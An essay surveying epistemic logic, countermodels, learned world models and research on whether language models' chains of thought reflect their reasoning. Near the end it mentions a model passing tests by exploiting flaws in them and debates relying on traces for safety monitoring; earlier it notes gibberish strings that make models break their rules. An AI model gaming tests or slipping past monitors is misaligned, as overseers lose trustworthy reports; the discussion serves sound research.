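AI researchers used to store an agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas, and counted the agent as knowing a fact if a program could prove it from them. Halpern and Vardi (1991) opposed this approach in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1994) describes the key step in their alternative as representing the agent's knowledge with a suitable semantic model. A program can then check whether the agent knows something by evaluating a formula in that model instead of proving a theorem.

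These models consist of several situations and a record of which ones each agent considers possible. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines an agent as knowing a statement if the statement is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

A puzzle in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) can be solved by listing the possible situations and removing those that each statement rules out. Each child in a group can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows whether they are muddy themselves. The children are perceptive and truthful, and they answer at the same time. Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben, and both are muddy. There are four possible situations: both muddy, only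 Ann, only Ben, and neither. The father's statement rules out "neither". If only Ann were muddy, she would see that Ben is clean. Ann is muddy in the only remaining situation where Ben is clean, so she would answer yes. But both children answer no, which rules out "only Ann" and, by the same reasoning, "only Ben". Only "both muddy" is left, so both say yes when the father asks again. In general, if k children are muddy, the muddy children all say yes at the kth question.

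Every step here crosses out a situation for a stated reason, and a reader can check each step separately, much like a line of a derivation. A derivation would have to include sentences about what Ann knows about what Ben doesn't know. Fagin and colleagues give a six-line formal proof that someone who knows "p and q" also knows p, and they remark that it shows how tedious such proofs are even for simple formulas. The same fact is easy to see with situations, because if "p and q" is true in every situation the person considers possible, then so is p.

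A drawback of models is their size. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that a program can evaluate a formula in a model in polynomial time, but that the model may need 2ⁿ situations for n basic facts. In the muddy children puzzle, two children require four situations, and thirty require more than a billion.

A model also has to include answers to questions on which the agent has no information. In their lecture slides, Nebel, Lindner and Engesser imagine an agent, Alfred, who knows only that Mary knows it is sunny. If Alfred stores this as the single formula "Mary knows it is sunny", he can't prove whether Tom knows it too, which is correct because he has no information about Tom. If he stores it as a model with one sunny situation, then Tom knows it is sunny, because the model contains no other situation. Alfred can add a cloudy situation that Tom cannot rule out, but in that model Tom does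 not know it is sunny, and Alfred has no grounds for that either. He needs a larger model that covers both cases. Formulas express partial information more compactly, which is probably the best argument for keeping them.

The objection is weaker when designers do know how a system works. The handbook that van Ditmarsch and colleagues introduce includes an example of a railroad crossing, where a train, a gate and a controller exchange signals. The designers want to know that the train is never at the crossing while the gate is up. They have a full description of the system, so they can have a program check whether this property holds in it.

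### How to check a countermodel

A countermodel is convenient evidence because evaluating a formula in a model takes no insight. The checker starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outward. The model lists which basic facts are true. "Not A" is true if A is false, and "A and B" is true if both parts are. "Every object has property P" is true if each object has P, and "some object has P" is true if at least one does. For "Ann knows A", the checker looks up the situations that Ann considers possible and checks whether A is true in all of them.

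Take a common mistake about controls. Every valve has a switch that controls it, and someone concludes that there is a switch that controls every valve. A countermodel needs two valves and two switches, with this list of who controls what:

| | Valve 1 | Valve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | yes | no |
| Switch 2 | no | yes |

Checking each valve shows that the premise is true, since switch 1 controls valve 1 and switch 2 controls valve 2. Checking each switch shows that the conclusion is false, since switch 1 does not control valve 2 and switch 2 does not control valve 1. The argument is therefore invalid, and readers can confirm this from the table without trusting the person or language model that produced it.

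Checking a proposed countermodel only requires looking up entries that are known in advance. With d objects and k nested uses of "every" or "some", there are at most dᵏ combinations to check. Finding a countermodel is harder because it involves searching through possible tables. Even two valves and two switches allow 16 different tables, and the number grows very fast with more objects. When a language model does this search and proposes a countermodel, the reader only has to do the lookups. Lean similarly checks proofs that a model has found, but evaluating a formula in a finite structure needs an even simpler program.

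A countermodel can only refute an argument, and checking it case by case requires a small enough structure. An infinite countermodel needs a finite description and a proof that the premises are true in the structure it describes.

### Programs as situation models

Few everyday questions come with a short list of possible situations, but a program can replace the list by generating situations one at a time. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model should translate what it reads into such a program and leave the reasoning to the program. They used Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on source code, to translate text into Church, a probabilistic programming language. A Church program can make random choices, and a user can ask what is likely given some observations.

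Their opening example is about a tug-of-war tournament. Josh beats Lio, and later a newcomer, Gabe, beats Josh. Is Gabe stronger than Josh, or was Josh just being lazy? A toy version in Python, with invented numbers, fits in a few lines:

```
from random import choice, random

def run():
    strength = {p: choice([2, 3]) for p in ("Josh", "Lio", "Gabe")}

    def pull(p):
        lazy = random() < 0.2
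        return strength[p] / 2 if lazy else strength[p]

    if pull("Josh") > pull("Lio") and pull("Gabe") > pull("Josh"):
        return strength
```

Each run generates a random situation in which every player has a strength of 2 or 3, with equal probability. In each match, a player has a 20% chance of being lazy and pulling half as hard. The last two lines keep the situation only if it matches the story. Wong and colleagues used this method, called rejection sampling, and describe it as the simplest and least efficient available. Of 10,000 runs, about 800 are kept. Gabe is stronger in about 336 of these, Josh is stronger in 200, and they are equally strong in 264, so the probability is 42% that Gabe is stronger and 25% that Josh is.

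If the program also records who was lazy, we can answer the other question from the same 800 situations. Josh was lazy in the match against Gabe in about 68% of them, compared with 20% before the result was known. This takes no further premise or rule, which supporters of mental models claim is the advantage of a picture over a formula. *What are mental models?* denies that mental models are probability distributions or physics simulations, partly because a simulation can't directly represent "not" or "or". A program that discards runs gets around this by putting "not" and "or" into the condition for keeping a run, so each run is still a definite situation.

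The program's assumptions are written out, so a reader who thinks that nobody slacks off in a tournament final can change 0.2 to 0.01 and run it again. Once the program exists, the language model has no further influence on the answer. But the program may misrepresent the story, and running it more times won't help a reader find the error. The version above leaves out fatigue, and nobody could tell that from its output. Sampling can also miss rare situations. Here a careful user could check every case instead of sampling, because three strengths and four pulls give only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. This is rarely possible with larger programs, and each new observation leaves fewer runs to sample from. In this example, two matches have already eliminated 92% of the runs.

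Wong and colleagues offered their examples as illustrations. They also had the language model write new concepts and whole new world models, and connected the programs to physics engines and planners. Earlier researchers had built such world models by hand. Codex is long out of date, and language models now routinely write and run code, so the translation step is much easier to attempt. A reader still has to judge whether the code describes the right situation.

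### Planning in a learned world model

Nobody can write a program for every situation that a robot might meet. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, has argued since 2022 that machines should learn their world models from observation and use them to plan. In outline, the system learns a function f that predicts the next state of the world from the current state s and an action a,

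sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

and a cost C that is high for undesirable states. Before acting, it tries out sequences of actions in f and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. A controller for the water system would predict what happens if the pump runs for ten more minutes, see an overflow coming, and choose to stop it after six. LeCun wants the states to be abstract summaries, because predicting every visible detail is hopeless and most details don't matter.

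He contrasts this with language models, which write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is less than 1% when e = 0.001 and n = 5,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can't repair a mistake. Language models do go back and correct themselves, and with a proof assistant to reject bad attempts, they have finished proofs millions of lines long. Errors can also build up when planning in a learned model, since each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

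People can check only part of the reasoning in LeCun's design. They can read the cost function if they wrote it, add terms that penalize dangerous states, and list the actions that the system considered. But the states are learned lists of numbers, which are no easier to read than a language model's activations. By contrast, people can inspect the reasoning in the muddy-children puzzle and the tug-of-war program because somebody wrote the situations in terms that people understand.

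### Model checking as proof search

Heath and Miller (2018) argue in *A proof theory for model checking* that derivations and situation models, treated so far as rivals, are less opposed than their history suggests. Engineers introduced model checking in the early 1980s for properties of programs that they found hard or impossible to prove with the methods of the time. In a later talk with the same title, Miller (2021) calls it a reaction against theorem proving and says one of its attractions is that an engineer who cannot prove a property can at least get help looking for a counterexample, such as a path to a state in which two processes both use a resource that only one should.

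Heath and Miller start with simple rules that hardly look like inference. Proving "A and B" requires proving both A and B, while proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them. For statements built from "true" and "false", these rules give the same results as a truth table, and a derivation that uses them records the evaluation. The check on the switches and valves is such a derivation. It starts with "switch 1 controls valve 1" and "switch 2 controls valve 2" and ends with "every valve has a switch that controls it".

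The correspondence is harder to maintain for claims about every object. A rule that copies the truth table needs one premise for each object, and there may be infinitely many. Heath and Miller's example is the claim that every member of {0, 1} is a member of {0, 1, 2}. Going through all the numbers means checking 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, even though every number after 1 passes trivially. People would instead suppose that x is a member of the first set, so that x is 0 or 1, and check those two cases. Reasoning from a supposition is ordinary deduction, and truth tables don't include it. Heath and Miller allow such steps, but only inside composite rules that still behave like evaluations as a whole. These rules let them turn a model checker's evidence, such as a path through a system's states or a winning strategy in a game, into a complete formal proof.

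This gives the mental logicians part of what they wanted, because a procedure that reads conclusions off a model follows rules that can be written down. But the two methods still differ in practice. Heath and Miller say that they shed no new light on the algorithms, so checking a billion situations takes as much computation as before. Reading a conclusion off a model also shows only that it is true in that model, while a proof from premises shows that it is true in every model where the premises hold. Someone who has to trust the result does have a different choice, however. In *A framework for proof certificates in finite state exploration*, Heath and Miller propose that a model checker should output its evidence as a formally defined document, so that a theorem prover can use the result without anyone having to prove the model checker correct.

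## The case for checking results and disregarding the written trace

Heath and Miller still want a program to produce evidence that another program can check. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in automated planning, would check only the answer when the program is a language model. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the text a language model writes before its answer can help it reach that answer without meaning what it appears to mean. They call this text "intermediate tokens" because they think "chain of thought" assumes too much. They think people should decide whether to trust an answer by testing it, with an outside checker such as a proof assistant where one exists, rather than by reading the intermediate tokens.

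During training, DeepSeek's R1 attempted many problems with checkable answers, each time writing a chain of thought and then an answer. A program graded the answers but not the chains of thought, and training made the attempts with right answers more likely. If one attempt at the pump problem reaches "the pump is off" by modus tollens and another reaches it by a fallacy, both earn the same reward.

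DeepSeek was particularly impressed that its language model wrote "aha" partway through a solution, as if it had had a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model's next pass differs from the one before only in having one more token to read. They are right about what carries over between passes, since everything a language model computes at a given point depends on the text so far. *State over Tokens* (2025) builds on this fact, arguing that the tokens keep a computation going across otherwise separate passes and that readers should interpret them as the state of that computation, not as English. But the same text can store a computation's state and also be readable. In long addition, the carried digits store the state of the sum, and anyone who can add can read them.

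Kambhampati's own explanation of how these systems work is "approximate retrieval". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. A language model has absorbed a vast number of worked solutions, and the tokens it writes fill its input with material that makes a suitable continuation likelier. He compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where it barely matters what the words are. The position paper gives a formal version, which it labels speculative. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

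P(the answer to T + A solves T) > P(the answer to T alone solves T),

and training teaches the language model to write a helpful A for each T. The inequality doesn't require A to make sense. As a precedent, Kambhampati and colleagues mention strings of gibberish that make language models break their rules when someone adds them to a prompt.

They claim only that intermediate tokens need not mean anything, and that any meaning may be accidental. They exempt tool calls, the commands a language model sends to other programs. A command to delete a file has to mean something because the file system will act on it, and the deletion may be impossible to undo. The claim is therefore modest, and one clear example would establish it. The advice to disregard traces needs more support, because it assumes that traces from the systems people actually use are too unreliable to be worth reading.

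### Directions for the wrong maze

The main example is *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from the same group. Nobody can say for certain whether a long trace in ordinary language is valid, so the group chose a task in which a program can check every step. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and a correct path.

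The search algorithm, A*, keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly picks the open cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It closes that cell, adds the free neighbors to the list, and carries on until it closes the goal. The record lists every opening and closing. A checker replays the record that the transformer writes, and rejects it if the transformer opens a wall, closes a cell that isn't open, or gives a path other than the one the record leads to. A single error makes the whole trace invalid.

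One transformer trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers had valid traces. Another, trained on cave-like mazes with loops, solved 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of its correct answers had valid traces. In a separate test on problems that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct answers had valid traces. So a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace, even when a model is trained only on valid traces.

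Valmeekam and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as a pronounced lack of correlation. Their tables imply that, across all five kinds of test maze, the first transformer wrote valid traces for about 96% of its correct answers and fewer than 2% of its wrong ones. This gap is partly due to the checker, which fails any trace that doesn't lead to the path given. Still, a valid trace was an excellent sign of a correct answer, though an invalid trace was a less reliable sign of a wrong one.

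In the more surprising experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the search records in the training data, so that each maze came with the record of a search through an unrelated maze, followed by the right path through the original one. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text. This time they used 50,000 examples and wrote the search records in English. The table shows the share of mazes each system solved, first on new mazes of the kind it trained on and then on an unfamiliar kind with long corridors.

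| Training examples | Small transformer, familiar mazes | Small transformer, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct record, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's record, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Training the small transformer on wrong records worked about as well as training it on right ones and far better than training it on none, even though none of the traces it then produced was valid. The version trained on cave-like mazes solved 89.1% of mazes with wrong records and 56.2% with right ones. Accuracy fell when the training data mixed right and wrong records, and recovered when nearly all were wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the transformer needs traces with a consistent form, whether or not they describe the maze correctly.

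Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, but the comparison with training on paths alone suggests otherwise. Training on wrong traces left Qwen3-8B slightly worse off than training on none, while correct traces raised its score on the long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%, with a valid trace for every correct answer. On one kind of cave-like maze, correct traces lowered the score from 61.5% to 53.4%, and wrong ones lowered it further, to 38.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes before and needed to learn little more than the format. Even so, the results for this larger model don't show that irrelevant text can replace relevant text.

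The group also trained the transformers further, rewarding them only for correct paths, much as R1 was rewarded for correct answers. For the transformer first trained on correct records of cave-like mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other transformer's traces stayed about as valid as before. Rewarding answers can therefore make traces less valid, though it doesn't have to.

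### Dots in place of words

Surprisingly, a search through the wrong maze helps, possibly because extra tokens give a transformer more positions at which to compute, whatever their content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this idea directly in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots.

Pfau and colleagues' main task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list cancel out, meaning that the digits in each place add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three cancel out because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. They gave a four-layer transformer with only 34 million parameters lists of twelve three-digit numbers. With dots before the answer, it was right every time. When it answered immediately, it was right 66% of the time, which they describe as near-random, although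 they had trained it for five times as long as the version with dots.

The dots can help because the work divides into independent parts. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of numbers, and the next layer can check whether a third number cancels the sum. The final position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. To confirm that the dots carried useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained transformer except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

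The transformer needed help to learn this method. Half of its training examples had a written chain of thought that listed the sums of pairs, which showed it how to split up the work. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Dots also didn't help in eight of nine runs when the written examples used steps that depended on earlier results. Dots add positions but no layers, so they can't replace a long series of dependent steps. The intermediate results of those steps have to pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues and Nwadike and colleagues argue.

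More recent language models can gain from dots without special training, which Pfau and colleagues thought unlikely for the models of 2024. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, and found that filler such as a row of numbers raised its score from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Filler raised its accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but by only three percentage points on adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. Large models, and not just small transformers, can therefore compute behind meaningless text. But a model that can use dots may still rely on the words when it writes out its reasoning, and these experiments don't test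 whether it does.

### An audit of steps that earned no reward

If rewarding only answers left the text free to mean anything, a language model trained that way would probably write a lot of nonsense. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on logic problems about people with made-up attributes. A problem might state that Alice is "abcde" and that anyone who is "abcde" is "bcdef", among many other facts, and then offer four conclusions, of which exactly one follows. A right answer in the required format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. Accuracy rose from 34% to 90%, and the average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600.

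For the audit, Wang and colleagues took four attempts at each of 500 new problems and kept the 1,768 of 2,000 that ended in the right answer. A simple program extracted every plain assertion of the form "Alice is abcde" or "Alice is not abcde", and skipped sentences with words such as "suppose" or "might". A symbolic theorem prover then tested whether each assertion followed from the facts in the problem. Of roughly 89,000 assertions, 94.6% passed. In 89.4% of the attempts, the final answer also followed from the earlier assertions. Wang and colleagues note that some of the remaining attempts may contain sound arguments that the audit cannot recognize, such as ruling out the other three conclusions.

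This is the best evidence against the view that such text is meaningful only by coincidence. The attributes are random strings that change with each problem, so the language model cannot have retrieved the conclusions from its training data. At most it retrieved patterns of inference and applied them to new terms, and it's hard to say how that differs from following a rule.

Traces appear much more reliable in the audit than in the maze experiments, partly because the audit scores each assertion separately, while the maze checker fails an entire trace for one mistake. If 94.6% of assertions are valid and mistakes occur independently, only about 6% of traces with 50 assertions would contain no mistakes. Mistakes probably cluster, so the real share is likely higher, but the two sets of percentages are still not comparable. Wang and colleagues also did not audit Qwen3-4B before this training,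 so it is unclear whether the reward made its steps more or less valid.

Wang and colleagues call their test a "proof-faithfulness audit", but it measures validity. The prover checks each assertion against the facts of the problem, not against the computation that led the language model to write it. Qwen3-4B could reach an answer internally and then write true statements that lead up to it, and it would still get a perfect score. The audit would also give credit for copying out the given facts, because the extraction program, as they describe it, does not exclude them. To learn whether the steps produced the answer, researchers have to intervene, for instance by planting a hint or deleting a step, and see what changes.

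### When nobody can check the answer

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, reported that the accuracy of AI reasoning systems collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. In the Quanta article, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, calls those results wrong and blames a training quirk in language models that are now obsolete. He says that systems from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

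Bubeck has the stronger case on performance. Failures in 2025 are weak evidence about later systems, one of which, from OpenAI, solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. Results from transformers with 34 million parameters are weaker evidence still. But Kambhampati does not dispute what current systems can do, and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". He disputes whether the text a language model writes explains its answer, and a model can get much better at answering without its text becoming a better explanation. Outsiders have trouble checking this because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish raw chains of thought. When the journalist asked how OpenAI's system had solved the unit distance problem, Bubeck said that anyone could go and look at its chain of thought. According to Quanta, what OpenAI had released was a summary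 that two experts rewrote using another of the company's language models.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the importance of how a system reaches its answers depends on the use. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins, relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and they seem to work. Bubeck takes a similar view of AI in research, where he finds it more productive to discuss what the systems can do. Mitchell worries that a system may be right for the wrong reasons, which matters most where nobody can verify the result. In the earlier example, a language model copied "the pump is off" from a supervisor's note. Someone standing next to the pump can check the answer without knowing where it came from, but someone in a distant control room needs to know the source, because the note may be out of date by tomorrow.

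Kambhampati's advice therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where an outside checker can often determine whether an answer is correct. For settings without such a checker, Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people who could not verify a language model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw its trace, or a summary of it, than if they saw the answer alone. This is a good reason not to offer traces to the public as explanations. The finding is less relevant to trained monitors who read traces for signs of trouble.

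Misconduct is the hardest case for checking only results. If a language model's code passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the test, the result looks fine, and the exploit may be easiest to spot in the chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues still think it is unwise to rely on intermediate tokens for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to the model's internal computation. This correspondence is faithfulness, a stricter standard than monitoring requires.

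The position paper also advises developers to stop making the text readable for its own sake. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and the company retrained it to write cleaner ones. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the retraining reduced accuracy without any measured improvement in validity. In another of their studies, R1's long, meandering traces were the best for training smaller language models but the hardest for readers to follow. A company that took the advice might gain some accuracy, but its monitors would lose whatever they now learn from reading the text.

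## How language models behave on problems that separate the two

A language model's correct and incorrect answers may offer clues to how it reached them, even if the text it writes is a poor guide. Mental logic and the theory of mental models predict different errors when people solve some reasoning problems, and researchers now give similar problems to language models.

Most of the systems in these experiments date from 2022 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The patterns in their errors are more useful, although interpreting them takes some care.

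### Judging an argument and refuting it

Rabern and colleagues divide logical skill into three tasks. In the first, a language model translates a sentence into a formula. In the second, it constructs a countermodel to an invalid argument written in formulas. In the third, it reads a few premises in words and picks which of six conclusions must be true.

One of their countermodel problems, put into words, has the premises "everything that is F is also G" and "a is G", and the conclusion "a is F". There are two objects, 0 and 1, and the language model must specify which objects are F, which are G, and which one is a. In one correct answer, only object 0 is F, both objects are G, and a is object 1. The first premise is then true because the only F is also G, and the second because object 1 is G. The conclusion is false because object 1 is not F. The operator who concludes that the pump is on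 because the tank is filling commits the same fallacy.

Many countermodels can refute the same argument, so a fixed answer key would not work. Rabern and colleagues use Z3, a program that either finds a way to make a set of formulas true together or establishes that there is none. Z3 checks whether the proposed structure, the premises and the negated conclusion are consistent together. They also used Z3 to work out which conclusions follow when they wrote the problems, and they use it to test whether a translated formula is equivalent to the intended one. Half of the problems stated in words use nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll, such as "all raths are uffish", so that knowledge of the world can't help. Average scores on the nonsense and English versions differed by less than two percentage points.

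GPT-4o, from 2024, got 86.3% of the validity problems right but built only 10.0% of the countermodels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% on validity and 13.3% on countermodels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built 42% of the countermodels, the most of the eight conventional systems. Two systems trained specifically for reasoning did far better on countermodels. Qwen3-32B built 89% of them, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, built 98.7% and scored 98.8% on validity.

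Rabern and colleagues say only that systems like GPT-4o may reach correct verdicts on validity without explicitly constructing countermodels. They are right not to conclude that GPT-4o used no situation models at all. An argument is invalid exactly when it has a countermodel, but the tasks differ in other ways. The validity problems are multiple-choice and written in words. Each offers one conclusion that follows and five that don't, so a language model that can derive the right one may ignore the other five without refuting any of them.

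The countermodel problems are written in formulas, and the answer must be a complete structure. A sample problem in the paper has three objects, three properties, three relations and three names, which allow nearly two trillion structures, too many for anyone to try them all. But two premises together require every object to have exactly one of the three properties, and every property to belong to some object. Each object must therefore have a different property, which rules out most of the structures. That step is a derivation, so even this task tests both kinds of reasoning.

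The errors on the validity problems support the same interpretation, and they aren't affected by the difference in format. In 58.4% of the wrong answers across all ten systems, the language model picked the correct conclusion but failed to reject at least one that doesn't follow.

Rabern and colleagues also tested whether practice with countermodels improves judgments of validity. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on 100,000 translations and 100,000 countermodels. Its score rose from 8.3% to 95.7% on translation and from zero to 22.7% on countermodels, but fell from 36.7% to 21.3% on validity. The validity score fell mostly because the model left more answers unfinished. The share of responses that reached an answer dropped from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses hardly changed, from 37.7% to 35.0%.

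If this language model had been judging validity by building countermodels internally, getting better at building them should have improved its judgments. The experiment is weak evidence that it wasn't judging validity this way, since 22.7% is still poor and the training included no validity problems that might have connected the two skills. Rabern and colleagues also leave open whether the systems that pass all three tasks reason with situation models or in some other way.

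When GPT-4o correctly judged that a conclusion didn't follow, it could seldom produce a countermodel to prove it. A reader could ask o3 for a countermodel and check it by looking up the entries.

### Mistakes that people make too

Like Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, the erotetic theory of reasoning predicts particular human errors. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus helped develop it, and its name comes from the Greek for "question". It holds that people treat a premise with several alternatives as a question and the next piece of information as an answer. They keep the alternative that best matches the answer and drop the rest, which saves effort but can eliminate possibilities that are still open. People can recover these possibilities by raising further questions, and the theory includes a proof that conclusions no further question would overturn are logically correct.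 The theory is closer to mental models than to mental logic because each alternative describes a possible situation.

In Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, the theory is introduced with this example:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
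- Sally has a king.

About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. According to the theory, they treat the first premise as a question about which of the two situations they are in. The premise mentions a king only in the first situation, so they take Sally's king as the answer. They drop the situation with John's queen, and in the one that remains, Mary has an ace. But if John has a queen, Sally has both a king and a jack, and Mary has no ace, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Someone who stopped to ask whether there could also be a king in John's situation would avoid the mistake.

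Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, using a program that calculates the theory's predictions. They set the problems in stories about alchemists, card games and newly discovered planets, and asked language models what, if anything, follows. In one problem, either moon 2 is visible to the naked eye or it isn't, and either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. That doesn't follow, because the first premise is always true and the second would be true if only asteroid B were visible. The theory predicts this error because both premises mention moon 2's visibility.

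Richardson and colleagues tested 38 language models, from early versions of Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5. One program checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and another checked whether each wrong conclusion was one the theory predicts. The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, with individual models ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. To measure capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. These ratings did not correlate with accuracy, but a larger share of the errors made by higher-rated models tended to match predicted human fallacies (rank correlation 0.36).

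The correlation of 0.36 is modest, with rank on capability accounting for about 13% of the variation in rank on fallacies. It also concerns the mix of errors, since higher-rated systems did not commit significantly more fallacies in total. The lack of progress in accuracy is less alarming than it sounds, because Richardson and colleagues chose problems that should trap people, and their published prompts tell the language model to answer immediately. Systems built for reasoning could still think first, within a limit of 2,400 tokens.

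Reversing the premises had a larger effect. If people hear that Sally has a king before they hear the alternatives, that fact does not yet answer a question, so the theory predicts fewer fallacies. After the reversal, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had committed a fallacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, and Gemma 3 27B 20%. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 systems. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some of these errors would probably have disappeared on a second attempt in the original order. In the example Richardson and colleagues print, the story also changed. The percentages therefore likely overstate the effect of order, though the theory did predict its direction.

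### A program that reasons with mental models

A syllogism combines two premises about three groups, such as "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists". There are 64 kinds, and 37 of them have no valid conclusion about the first and last groups. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) gave all 64 to four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model and compared the models' answers with those of 139 people. On the other 27 kinds, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time.

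The systems made some of the same errors as people. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong, because some artists could be chemists without being bakers. If there are bakers, it follows that some chemists are not artists, but conclusions of this kind made up only 3% of people's answers. The mistaken conclusion was one of the three errors people made most confidently, and PaLM 2 also made all three with unusual confidence.

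Eisape and colleagues interpreted the answers using mReasoner, a program that implements the theory of mental models. Given the artists, bakers and chemists above, it might build a model with three people: one who is all three, one who is an artist and a baker, and one who is only an artist. The program can stop there and wrongly conclude that some artists are chemists. Or it can search for a counterexample, such as by splitting the first person into an artist who bakes and a chemist who bakes. The premises are still true, but no artist is a chemist, so the program answers that nothing follows.

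Four settings control how many people the program represents, how typical they are, how often it searches for counterexamples, and what it does when it finds one. It can either weaken its conclusion, for example from "all" to "some", or give up and answer "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues ran 1,296 versions with different settings, and 923 finished in time. They recorded how often each version gave each of eight conclusions to each of the 27 syllogisms, for a total of 216 numbers per version. In a statistical analysis of these numbers, one dimension accounted for 77% of the variation between versions. Versions at the high end of this dimension searched for counterexamples more often and were more likely to weaken a conclusion than to give up.

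Eisape and colleagues then placed PaLM 2's answers on the same scale. Larger versions were closer to the end where mReasoner searches for counterexamples. This could mean only that they were more accurate, so Eisape and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the errors. Position on the new scale did not correlate with accuracy but had a correlation of 0.6 with mReasoner's tendency to search, and the larger versions still scored higher.

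This is a clever use of errors, but it assumes much of what we want to find out. Any set of answers can be placed on a scale derived from mReasoner, even answers from a system that never represents a situation. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test rival theories, such as Lance Rips's mental rules, in the same way. The analysis also leaves out the 37 syllogisms from which nothing follows, where a search for counterexamples should matter most. PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows", so its accuracy on these syllogisms was close to zero. This was partly due to the prompt, since asking in another way could elicit the answer, but it is odd behavior for a system that is supposed to be looking for counterexamples.

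### What human-like errors can show

If language models make the errors we would expect from a reasoner who builds situation models and overlooks some of them, it doesn't follow that they build situation models. Something else could cause the same errors, just as something other than the pump could be filling the tank in the pump fallacy.

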